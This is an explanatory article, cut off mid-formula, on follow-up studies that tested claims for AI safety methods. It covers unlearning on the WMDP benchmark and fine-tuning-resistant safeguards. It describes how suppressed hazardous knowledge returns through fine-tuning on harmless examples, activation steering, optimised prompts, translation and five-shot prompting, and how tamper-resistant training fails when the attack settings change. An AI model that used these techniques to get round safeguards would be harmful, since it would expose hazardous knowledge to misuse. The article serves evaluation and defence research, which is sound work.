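# Follow-up studies that narrowed broad claims for AI safety methods

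## What it means to claim that a safety method works in general

A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI model less dangerous or easier to check. Researchers usually introduce one with tests on a few models and tasks. Other people, and sometimes the researchers themselves, then say it works in general, and follow-up studies test that broader claim.

One example is unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and an unlearning method that reduced two language models' accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions to near the level of guessing. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that one of those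 models, Zephyr-7B, answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material raised its accuracy back to 61.6%.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers do it to give a model new habits, but anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model the answers to a biology exam, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning in some form. Unlearning methods still have this weakness. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it compared withstood fine-tuning, although *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes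 a newer technique after which less of the knowledge returns.

### Five dimensions of scope

A claim's scope is the set of models, tasks, inputs, later changes to the model and competing methods over which its result is supposed to hold. The table lists these five dimensions alongside the evaluation that came with the WMDP questions.

| Dimension | Question | The WMDP evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Which models, of what size and origin? | Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, with 7 and 34 billion weights |
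| Tasks | Which knowledge or behaviour, and which abilities should stay intact? | Multiple-choice questions in biology and cybersecurity, plus tests of general knowledge and conversation |
| Inputs | Which wordings, formats and hostile prompts? | One standard question format, plus an automated attack on one prompt per domain |
| Later changes | Does the effect outlast fine-tuning and other edits? | Fine-tuning on the full set of hazardous texts, which restored the abilities |
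| Competing methods | Better than what? | Three other unlearning methods, on Zephyr-7B only |

The entry on fine-tuning relies on Łucki and colleagues' description of the earlier work. Li and colleagues were considering a model behind a company's interface, where outsiders see only its outputs, while Łucki and colleagues assumed full access to the weights. Part of the disagreement is therefore about scope.

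Social scientists discuss this problem as external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the textbook definition, which is whether a causal relationship holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. It also recommends that each study name the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation its claim covers, and the further evidence that would extend the claim. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) includes a similar statement. Its data come from two customer-service domains and two models of one family, and it describes its framework, but not its percentages, as likely to apply in other settings.

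In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) ask, among other things, whether the effect of unlearning extends to other ways of expressing the same content, whether harmless abilities survive, and whether the knowledge is hard to relearn. These questions concern inputs, tasks and later changes, respectively.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes external validity from construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures the intended property. A model's score on hazardous questions can fall because the model has lost the knowledge or because it has stopped showing it. Repeating the same test on fifty more models would not determine which explanation is correct.

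### What a clean result can bound

To claim that a safety method works in general is to claim that it works for every combination of model, task, input and later change within a stated scope. A claim of superiority adds that the method outperforms every competing method in a given set on each of those combinations. Ten models, ten tasks, a hundred wordings and ten later changes make 100,000 combinations, and an evaluation tests only a small part of them. One failure is enough to refute the general claim. Passing tests can't prove it unless they cover every combination, but if they are a random sample, they can put an upper bound on the failure rate.

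Let p be the share of combinations on which the method fails. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n = 3 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the true share of failures is 63%, and after n = 30 it is 9.5%. If the true share were above the bound, a run of that length without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the formula to 20 tests without a failure and gets 13.9%. *R-BED* (2026) calculates that a bound below 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, and one below 0.1% requires 2,995. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut for the same calculation, 3/n for n above 30, to surgeons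 who reported a series of operations without complications.

The automated attack in the WMDP evaluation used only two prompts. Even if they had been drawn at random, two failed attacks would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the attack succeeding on up to 78% of prompts. Li and colleagues claimed about as much as two prompts can support, calling the experiment qualitative and its outcome a signal.

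What counts as one test also matters. Putting a thousand questions to each of three models produces 3,000 answers but samples only three models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in a cluster and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree. With clusters of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If all the answers from one model passed or failed together, ρ would be 1, the 3,000 answers would count as three, and the bound would return to 63%. Kaur calls the correction a first approximation. She also warns that an expert who sends a hundred probing prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

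A benchmark result with no failures is still useful, as Kaur argues against other critics of safety benchmarks. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59.4%. Passing every prompt on a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore good evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

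The calculation does not hold when the developer picked the tests. Kaur shows why using a distribution Q, from which the tests come, and a distribution P, which covers the situations the model meets in use. A clean run limits the failure rate only under Q. Suppose the method fails only in situations that are very rare under Q but make up almost all of P. A large number of tests can then all come back clean, even though the method fails nearly every time someone relies on it. Drawing a conclusion about P requires an assumption about how P and Q are related, and running more tests does not supply it. Li and colleagues sensibly chose two of the strongest open models of their sizes, but these are not a random sample of the models on which others might use the method. A developer who adjusts a method while watching the test scores weakens the inference further, because the clean result then partly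 reflects those adjustments.

Statistical methods can solve part of this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops when satisfied. The basic version requires test inputs drawn at random from the deployment distribution. An extension allows tests from a different distribution if the shift between the two is known. A developer might estimate that shift from logs for wordings or user requests, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it for models that do not exist yet.

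An average, even a well-sampled one, also answers the wrong question when someone will go looking for the worst case. Take a method that fails on one prompt in a thousand. An ordinary user will rarely notice, but a person who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and a skilled person needs fewer. Łucki and colleagues accordingly count unlearning as unsuccessful if at least one way exists to recover significant accuracy without teaching the knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, express a similar standard as a formula. The developer looks for the unlearning procedure U that achieves

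min over U of max over attacks of (expected accuracy on the supposedly removed facts after the attack).

Worst-case testing judges a safety method by the most successful attack against it. If nine attacks leave a model's score at 25% and a tenth restores it to 60%, the average of 28.5% looks like success, but the worst-case result is 60%. Such testing can quickly refute a claim of robustness, but nobody can try every attack, so failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that the testers were skilled and thorough.

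### Narrowed, overturned, upheld

A follow-up study narrows a claim when the claim holds only within a smaller scope, and overturns it when the claim fails within its original scope. It upholds the claim when the claim passes a test that could have refuted it, which excludes tests that any method would pass.

A single paper can contain several claims of different breadth, so the verdict depends on which claim is being judged. Li and colleagues wrote in their abstract that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use", but in their introduction that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that malicious users need. (Jailbreaking a model means getting past its safeguards, usually with a specially written prompt.) The return to 61.6% is little evidence against the first claim but direct evidence against the second.

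All three verdicts differ from a failed replication, in which someone repeats the original test and does not get the original result. In the WMDP case, repeating the test gave nearly the same result. Li and colleagues had reported that Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Łucki and colleagues got 64.4% and 29.9% with the publicly released unlearned model. (One version of the original paper names its method CUT; later studies test the method released with WMDP under the name RMU.) The dispute is over what these scores showed about the model.

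Researchers can disagree about whether a repeated experiment is a replication or a different test. FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide from an open-science network, describes an experiment repeated in summer instead of winter. The change of season is irrelevant to a theory of colour perception, so the repeat is a close replication, but it matters if the study is about people's current taste for tea. The same applies to claims about safety methods. A reworded question is a fair test of the claim that a model has lost some knowledge, but not of a claim that covers only the model's score on one set of questions.

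The economist Michael Clemens wanted to distinguish replication from robustness testing, which varies the analysis to see whether a result holds. *Replication Talk Costs Lives* (2015) disputes this distinction. It is useful for safety methods because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. If a result does not reappear when researchers repeat the original test, they recheck the code and the data. If it reappears on the original test but not on a new one, they should narrow the claim.

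### Kinds of follow-up

Follow-up studies of safety methods mostly make one of five changes. One is to add a new baseline, which is a simpler or established method that a new method must beat on the same test. Authors choose their own baselines, and a later study may add a stronger one, perhaps just a well-written instruction to the model. This can disprove the claim that the new method is the best, even if all the original scores are correct.

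A claim that a safety method works in general can also mean that it works on new data, which matters most for detectors. Many detectors of falsehood or deception work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the products, and a high sum counts as a detection. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, three deceptive and three honest texts form nine pairs, and a detector that ranks eight of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can score well and still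 raise far too many false alarms at the threshold its users have set. The score also applies only to the data it was measured on. A distribution shift, a difference in kind between the data a method was built on and the data it is later applied to, can lower the AUROC without any change to the probe.

Other follow-ups keep the method and the data but change the test procedure, such as the question format, the scoring rule or the judge. This alone can change the result. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the most capable AI judge gave different verdicts depending on the information in its prompt. Researchers can also test the metric by running a null baseline, which is a deliberately uninformative version of the method. If it scores about as well as the real one, a high score is little evidence that the method works.

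The remaining kind is a harder attempt at recovery, as in the fine-tuning of Zephyr-7B, but such attempts are also limited in scope. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on harmless related material can teach a model some of the missing knowledge even if it never had it, so a rise in accuracy is not necessarily recovery. Deeb and Roger had designed their test to avoid that problem. They chose facts that give little help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. For knowledge the models had acquired in their original training, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning.

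## Unlearning: was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Unlearning can lower a model's score on a set of questions in two ways. It can remove the information behind the answers from the weights, or it can suppress that information, leaving it in the weights but adding something that keeps it out of the model's output. Either can produce a score near 25% on four-option questions, so the score alone does not show which has happened.

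The distinction matters because suppression can be undone, which gives back the original model. If the knowledge was removed, someone who wanted to restore it would have to find the information elsewhere and train the model on it.

Deeb and Roger give removal an exact definition. Take a question with two equally plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (The right answer is 1948.) Now imagine a second world in which the right answer is 1949, and in which developers train the same model and apply the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights will not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Let θ be the weights after training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the correct answer. Removal is complete if and only if

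I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A choice between two equally likely years carries one bit of uncertainty. If someone could work out the right year from the unlearned weights nine times in ten, at least 0.53 bits would remain.

Nobody can compute this for a model with billions of weights, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They change the model or its input in a way that could not supply the answer, then check whether the model gives the answer again. If it does, the information was still in the weights. Otherwise, the information may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right change. The definition also applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge, so it excludes skills such as programming.

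### The original claim and its tests

Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark in 2024, along with a method, CUT, that they said "removes hazardous knowledge, while retaining general model capabilities". In a revised version of the paper, they cut the benchmark to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

RMU fine-tunes a model on two collections of text. The forget set holds hazardous material, which for biology means the research papers behind the benchmark's questions. The retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. Write h(t) for the activations that one chosen layer produces at token t, a word or piece of a word, and h₀(t) for the activations of an untouched copy of the model. The loss then has two parts:

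forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the hazardous texts

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the harmless texts

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss.

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, c sets the size of the target, and α weights the retain loss. Suppose the layer had two activations instead of thousands, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 0) contributes 5² + 8² = 89 to the forget loss, and training pushes its activations towards (6, 8) whatever the token means. On harmless text, the retain loss starts at zero and grows if the activations drift from their original values.

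After training, hazardous text produces very large activations that the later layers cannot process properly, and the model outputs gibberish. Neither part of the loss refers to any stored fact, so a model could satisfy both by detecting hazardous text and scrambling it, while leaving the knowledge intact elsewhere in the weights. Li and colleagues, who update only three layers, write that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The history of the method also suggests this. CUT was meant to push activations in a novice-like direction, but further experiments showed that the effect came from the size of the activations, so a random direction worked equally well.

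The revised paper reports these accuracies, in percent, before and after RMU. MMLU is a widely used exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

On Zephyr-7B, the most effective of the three competing methods lowered biology accuracy only to 43.8%, and it reduced the model's MMLU score by seven points. RMU also worked on 122 biology questions that the researchers had considered too sensitive to publish. But it was imprecise. The researchers wanted to keep introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, yet Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65% to 45% in computer security.

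Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge in three ways. First, they trained linear probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer. The probes scored barely above guessing, and the researchers concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Second, they ran the automated attack on two prompts, using an algorithm called GCG to search for text that makes a model comply. The attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed against the unlearned model after 2,500. Third, in a test reported in an appendix, they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the hazardous cybersecurity texts restored its performance.

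The paper left relearning in openly released models to future work. Its fine-tuning test also could not show whether the knowledge had been removed or only suppressed, because the model may have learned the answers again from the hazardous texts.

### Recovery with harmless data, or with no training

The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used to restore Zephyr-7B came from the harmless retain set. They also tried several changes that involve no training, and repeated every test on two other versions of Zephyr-7B. One was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that trains a model away from chosen answers, and the other with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

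| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adding optimised text to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Altering activations while the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

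The last row is the best evidence of suppression. The weights stayed as RMU had left them, so they must already have contained the information behind the correct answers. Łucki and colleagues used the original model to choose the alteration, which could in principle have added information. But the alteration consists of one direction per layer, which seems too little to hold the answers to more than 400 questions.

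These results help explain why the first two tests in the WMDP paper found no hazardous knowledge. Probes read activations, and RMU disrupts the activations whenever hazardous text appears, so a probe can fail even if the knowledge is still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues warn that this disruption also interferes with the standard form of GCG. A version of GCG adapted to RMU raised accuracy to 53.9%.

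In four of the five recovery tests, the model unlearned with RMU regained more accuracy than the model trained to refuse. Developers had hoped that unlearning would be the stronger safeguard because it would leave nothing for a successful attacker to find. RMU did less damage to general knowledge, however, scoring 57.1% on MMLU against 49.7% for the refusal-trained model. NPO resisted recovery best overall, but it also lowered the MMLU score, to 52.1%.

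Łucki and colleagues found that some prompts made the RMU model fluent again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prompts that restored the most multiple-choice accuracy did not always restore normal conversation. The restored scores are therefore better evidence of what the weights contain than of how much help a malicious user would get.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested free-form answers instead. They built a small fine-tuning set from public articles loosely related to 15 WMDP questions, and checked that it contained no direct answer to any test question. They then asked the models 70 questions without answer options and had GPT-4 score the replies. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent (training that makes the hazardous text less likely) and 5.2 after fine-tuning on the public material.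 With NPO, another unlearning method, the score fell to 1 and rose to 5.08 after the same fine-tuning.

This experiment is less conclusive than it looks because the score reflects how relevant a reply is to the question, and a fluent but mistaken reply can be relevant. Related articles may also help a model work out an answer that they do not state. Hu and colleagues ran a tighter test with invented authors. They unlearned a set of facts about these authors from a small model, Phi-1.5, then fine-tuned it on some of the facts, leaving out every mention of one book by each author. If the unlearning had been light, the model could then name the missing books in more than 70% of cases, including titles nobody could deduce, such as *Le Petit Sultan*. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

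### How much prompting alone recovers

An outsider who can only send text to a model cannot use most of these techniques. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) tried methods that such a person could use, including translating or rephrasing the question and five-shot prompting, which places five solved questions before the real one. They compared RMU with LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent. They report in the abstract that five-shot prompting or simple rephrasing can increase accuracy more than tenfold.

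The detailed results support a narrower claim. The tenfold increases occurred only when LLMU was used on Llama 3 8B and the questions were translated. Translating the biology questions into Hindi raised accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4%. Translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi raised it from 1.0% to 17.8%, the largest relative increase in the study, but accuracy was still below the 25% expected from guessing. Five-shot prompting multiplied accuracy by about 3.5 at most. With RMU, the largest gain in percentage points came in a separate experiment on unlearning biology in general, where five-shot prompting raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%. This was well above guessing but far below the 69.6% it had scored before unlearning.

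Scores can fall below 25% because Doshi and Cooper Stickland count any output other than one of the four options as wrong. They also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered, and dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share answered. In the Farsi case, that share rose from about 2% to 38%. The model was right on 46.8% of the questions it answered, almost exactly the original model's 46.6% on the full set. The answered questions may have been easier than average, but the most likely explanation is that LLMU had mainly stopped the model from answering. This is better evidence of suppression than the tenfold increase, which is so large mainly because accuracy started near zero.

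After RMU was applied to Llama 3 8B, no prompt recovered useful accuracy on the WMDP questions, so prompting alone would have suggested that the knowledge had been removed. Doshi and Cooper Stickland then fine-tuned the model on general web text, and its accuracy on the biology questions rose to 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for the original model.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

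Using very little data makes it less likely that fine-tuning taught the model the answers. But Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost the knowledge would relearn it, so there is no standard for judging whether a recovery is suspiciously fast.

They avoid the problem by using unrelated facts. After a developer applies unlearning to all of them, a tester randomly divides the facts into a set T for retraining and a set V for the final test, fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and measures its accuracy on V. Because the facts are unrelated, retraining on T cannot teach the model the answers in V, but it may lift a suppression that covers both sets.

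The scores in this example are invented. A model can date 100 unrelated events, including Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and the release of Pac-Man in 1980. Each question offers four years, and after unlearning, the model gets about a quarter of them right. The tester retrains it on the dates of 80 events, including the Spanish one, then tests it on the other 20, including Pac-Man. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king doesn't help the model date an arcade game. If unlearning removed the dates, the model should get about 5 of the 20 right by guessing. If it gets 16 right, the dates must still have been in the weights, because guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a million attempts.

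Deeb and Roger summarise such results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

They also retrain the original model, because practice with the question format could raise its score. If the original model then gets 17 of the 20 questions right, the recovery rate in the example is 16/17, or 94%.

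They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- the years of major twentieth-century events
- questions from unrelated groups of MMLU subjects
- WMDP questions, after aggressive filtering for overlap had reduced 3,260 of them to 785
- invented birthdays of invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning

Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the final measurement. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to make the models unlearn the facts, but retrained and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so that they would not mistake a failure to answer in one format for the loss of a fact. They compared RMU with gradient difference, which makes the unwanted text less likely while training normally on text worth keeping, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The main results include only models that lost no more than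 5% of their accuracy on the material worth keeping.

On the three sets of facts from the model's original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Guessing alone would give a rate above zero, because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, guessing would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% due to guessing from both scores would put recovery at about 81%, which still means that most of the knowledge had survived.

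Stronger unlearning did not stop retraining from recovering lost accuracy. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain had dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on the held-back dates. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

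Two further experiments check the test itself. In one, the researchers retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-back ones was 31.2%. This is slightly above guessing, but it is the best result from several training settings, and picking the best tends to raise such a figure by chance. In the other, they built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test therefore gives a low score when there is nothing to recover, and it detected hidden knowledge when the researchers knew it was there.

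### When the facts came from fine-tuning

In the ordinary test on invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to the rate expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts from the model's original training and are easier to erase. They conclude that evaluations based on added facts may overstate how robust an unlearning method is. Such evaluations are common because the model cannot have learned invented facts anywhere else.

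This conclusion is based on one dataset, and a mistake in that dataset once reversed the result. In an earlier version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods. They describe this in an appendix.

Hu and colleagues' experiment with invented authors is also a partial counterexample. Those facts also came from fine-tuning, and gradient ascent failed to remove them when the unlearning was light. The two studies differ in model, strength of unlearning and how closely the retraining material relates to the test. Success in removing added facts seems to be weak evidence about facts from original training. It is less certain that added facts are always easy to remove.

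Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low recovery rate in their test is consistent with removal but does not prove it. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would leave the others hidden. The test also needs independent facts, and much dangerous ability does not consist of these. Writing attack software, for example, draws on overlapping skills, so a tester could not retrain half of them without improving the rest.

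### Does the developers' reply rescue the claim?

The main defence of RMU is that fine-tuning after unlearning falls outside the threat it was meant to address. Li and colleagues state that a company that keeps its model private can always apply unlearning last. A WMDP co-author later gave critics the same defence, writing that the paper had mostly considered customers who fine-tune a model through a provider's interface, after which the provider can still intervene. The co-author also doubted whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method.

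The defence works against part of the evidence. If the provider applies RMU after a customer fine-tunes the model, and the customer then receives only text, the customer cannot fine-tune again or alter activations. The fine-tuning results of Łucki, Deeb and their co-authors neither refute nor confirm a claim restricted to that arrangement. The fine-tuning test in the WMDP paper ran in the opposite order, with unlearning first. A provider relying on this defence would have to apply RMU to every customer's model separately and check each time that the customer's legitimate changes had survived.

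The scope that Li and colleagues chose includes jailbreaking, which needs only text, so it cannot be used to defend the statement that unlearned models lack hazardous knowledge "even if they are jailbroken". The evidence from simple prompts is mixed. Doshi and Cooper Stickland recovered nothing useful on the WMDP questions from Llama 3 8B after RMU, but they did recover some accuracy when RMU had targeted general biology. Deeb and Roger cite a later study, with the same first author as the WMDP paper, in which hand-written attacks succeeded against RMU although many automated ones had failed. The text that Łucki and colleagues optimised also works as part of a prompt, though they needed the model's weights to find it.

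These studies therefore overturn the claim that RMU removes hazardous knowledge, at least for the models and questions they tested. A narrower claim remains, that RMU greatly reduces correct answers to ordinary hazardous questions with little loss of general knowledge, as long as nobody changes the model afterwards. That may still be useful. Deeb and Roger note that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, though they prefer removal as a goal because resistance to jailbreaks is so difficult to measure. But a provider who controls the final model can also use refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Unlearning was supposed to add protection that would hold when those failed, which it does not do if the knowledge is only suppressed.

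### Newer methods

Researchers in 2026 still use RMU as a baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher on MMLU, for both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. The better retention of general knowledge is a real improvement, but the lower hazardous score is harder to interpret. RMU had already brought Zephyr-7B within about six points of guessing while most of the knowledge remained recoverable, so two methods that both score near 25% could have removed very different amounts of knowledge.

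Recovery tests are more informative here, but even a good result can be ambiguous. When less knowledge returns after fine-tuning, as with the technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the technique may have removed more knowledge or made the suppression harder to undo. Retraining on independent facts could help distinguish these explanations if the facts came from the model's original training and the testers tried a wide range of training settings. When Deeb and Roger tried enough settings on a model built to resist fine-tuning, its accuracy on the held-back facts matched that of the original model after fine-tuning.

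## Safeguards claimed to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples undid most of the unlearning in Zephyr-7B. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot reapply a safeguard that fine-tuning has removed. Several research groups have therefore built safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, a property they call durability or tamper resistance.

### Durability is a claim about a budget

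No safeguard can survive unlimited fine-tuning. With enough hazardous text and computing power, someone could teach the material to any sufficiently large model, even one that had never seen it. A durability claim therefore needs to specify the fine-tuning it covers, including the data, the number of steps and the training settings. A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of texts. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and the optimiser, the rule for computing each update from a batch.

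Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this precise. Let θ be the released weights and A an attack, defined by its optimiser, its step sizes, its sampling of the data and the weights it may change. They write τ(θ; A) for the number of steps before the model's expected loss on the attack data falls to a chosen threshold. Against a whole family of attacks,

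durability = min over attacks A of τ(θ; A).

If three fine-tuning attacks remove a safeguard in 400, 150 and 30 steps, its durability against them is 30 steps. Researchers who had tried only the first attack would have reported 400. A fourth attack could lower the figure but not raise it, so every published durability figure is an upper limit.

Step counts from different papers are also hard to compare because batch sizes vary. Two hundred steps use at most 1,600 texts with batches of eight, and more with larger batches. The choice of data often matters as much as the amount.

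### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made fine-tuning attacks part of the training itself. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard and repeats a cycle. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how well the safeguard has held up in the copy, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training minimises

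λ · (average over simulated attacks A of L_safe(A(θ))) + L_retain(θ).

A(θ) is the model's weights after the attack. L_safe is high when the attacked copy has become dangerous, L_retain is high when the original has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Ordinary unlearning, by contrast, scores only the unattacked model.

The first version of the paper's abstract claimed that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The attacks simulated in training were far shorter, so the claim depended on resistance carrying over to longer attacks and to kinds of attack not used in training.

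Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that safeguards that appeared durable could fail after small changes in procedure, without a new kind of attack. These changes included the random order of the training data, the fine-tuning software, modest adjustments to the training settings and the template used for the test questions.

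Randomness alone can make a single reported result unreliable. Suppose fine-tuning breaks a safeguard in one run out of five, depending on the order of the data. A developer who tests once will probably see the safeguard hold, but an attacker who runs the same procedure ten times has an 89% chance of breaking it at least once.

A later version of the TAR abstract claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps instead of thousands. Even that may be too high, since the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, discussed below, says that methods applied after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The re-evaluation overturned the original claim for an attacker who can vary the settings, but TAR may still slow down some kinds of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* observes that defences of this type typically do more damage to the model's other behaviour.

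### Protecting against small shifts in the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replaced the simulated attack with a simpler one. They borrowed sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly in any direction. Applied to unlearning, it minimises

(max over shifts δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ)) + λ · L_retain(θ),

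where L_forget is low when the unwanted knowledge stays hidden. The number ρ is also a budget, but one measured as a distance. Fine-tuning that moves the weights further than ρ falls outside what the training prepared for. Fan and colleagues reported much better resistance to relearning from a small number of the forgotten texts.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) tested the same idea with more fine-tuning. It used the design with independent facts described in the previous section, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. The fine-tuning ran for 100 passes over the hazardous questions, or 30 over a set of historical dates, and the reported score is the highest smoothed accuracy during fine-tuning. The model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning and 27.7% after unlearning with NPO combined with sharpness-aware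 training. Fine-tuning then raised the score to 57.7%, removing all the protection this combination had provided.

The paper's own proposal rests on an account of why fine-tuning works so well. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others. The paper finds that existing unlearning methods mostly change the activations along the few directions with the greatest variation, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Its approximate theory predicts that, after T steps, the share reversed along direction k is

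1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

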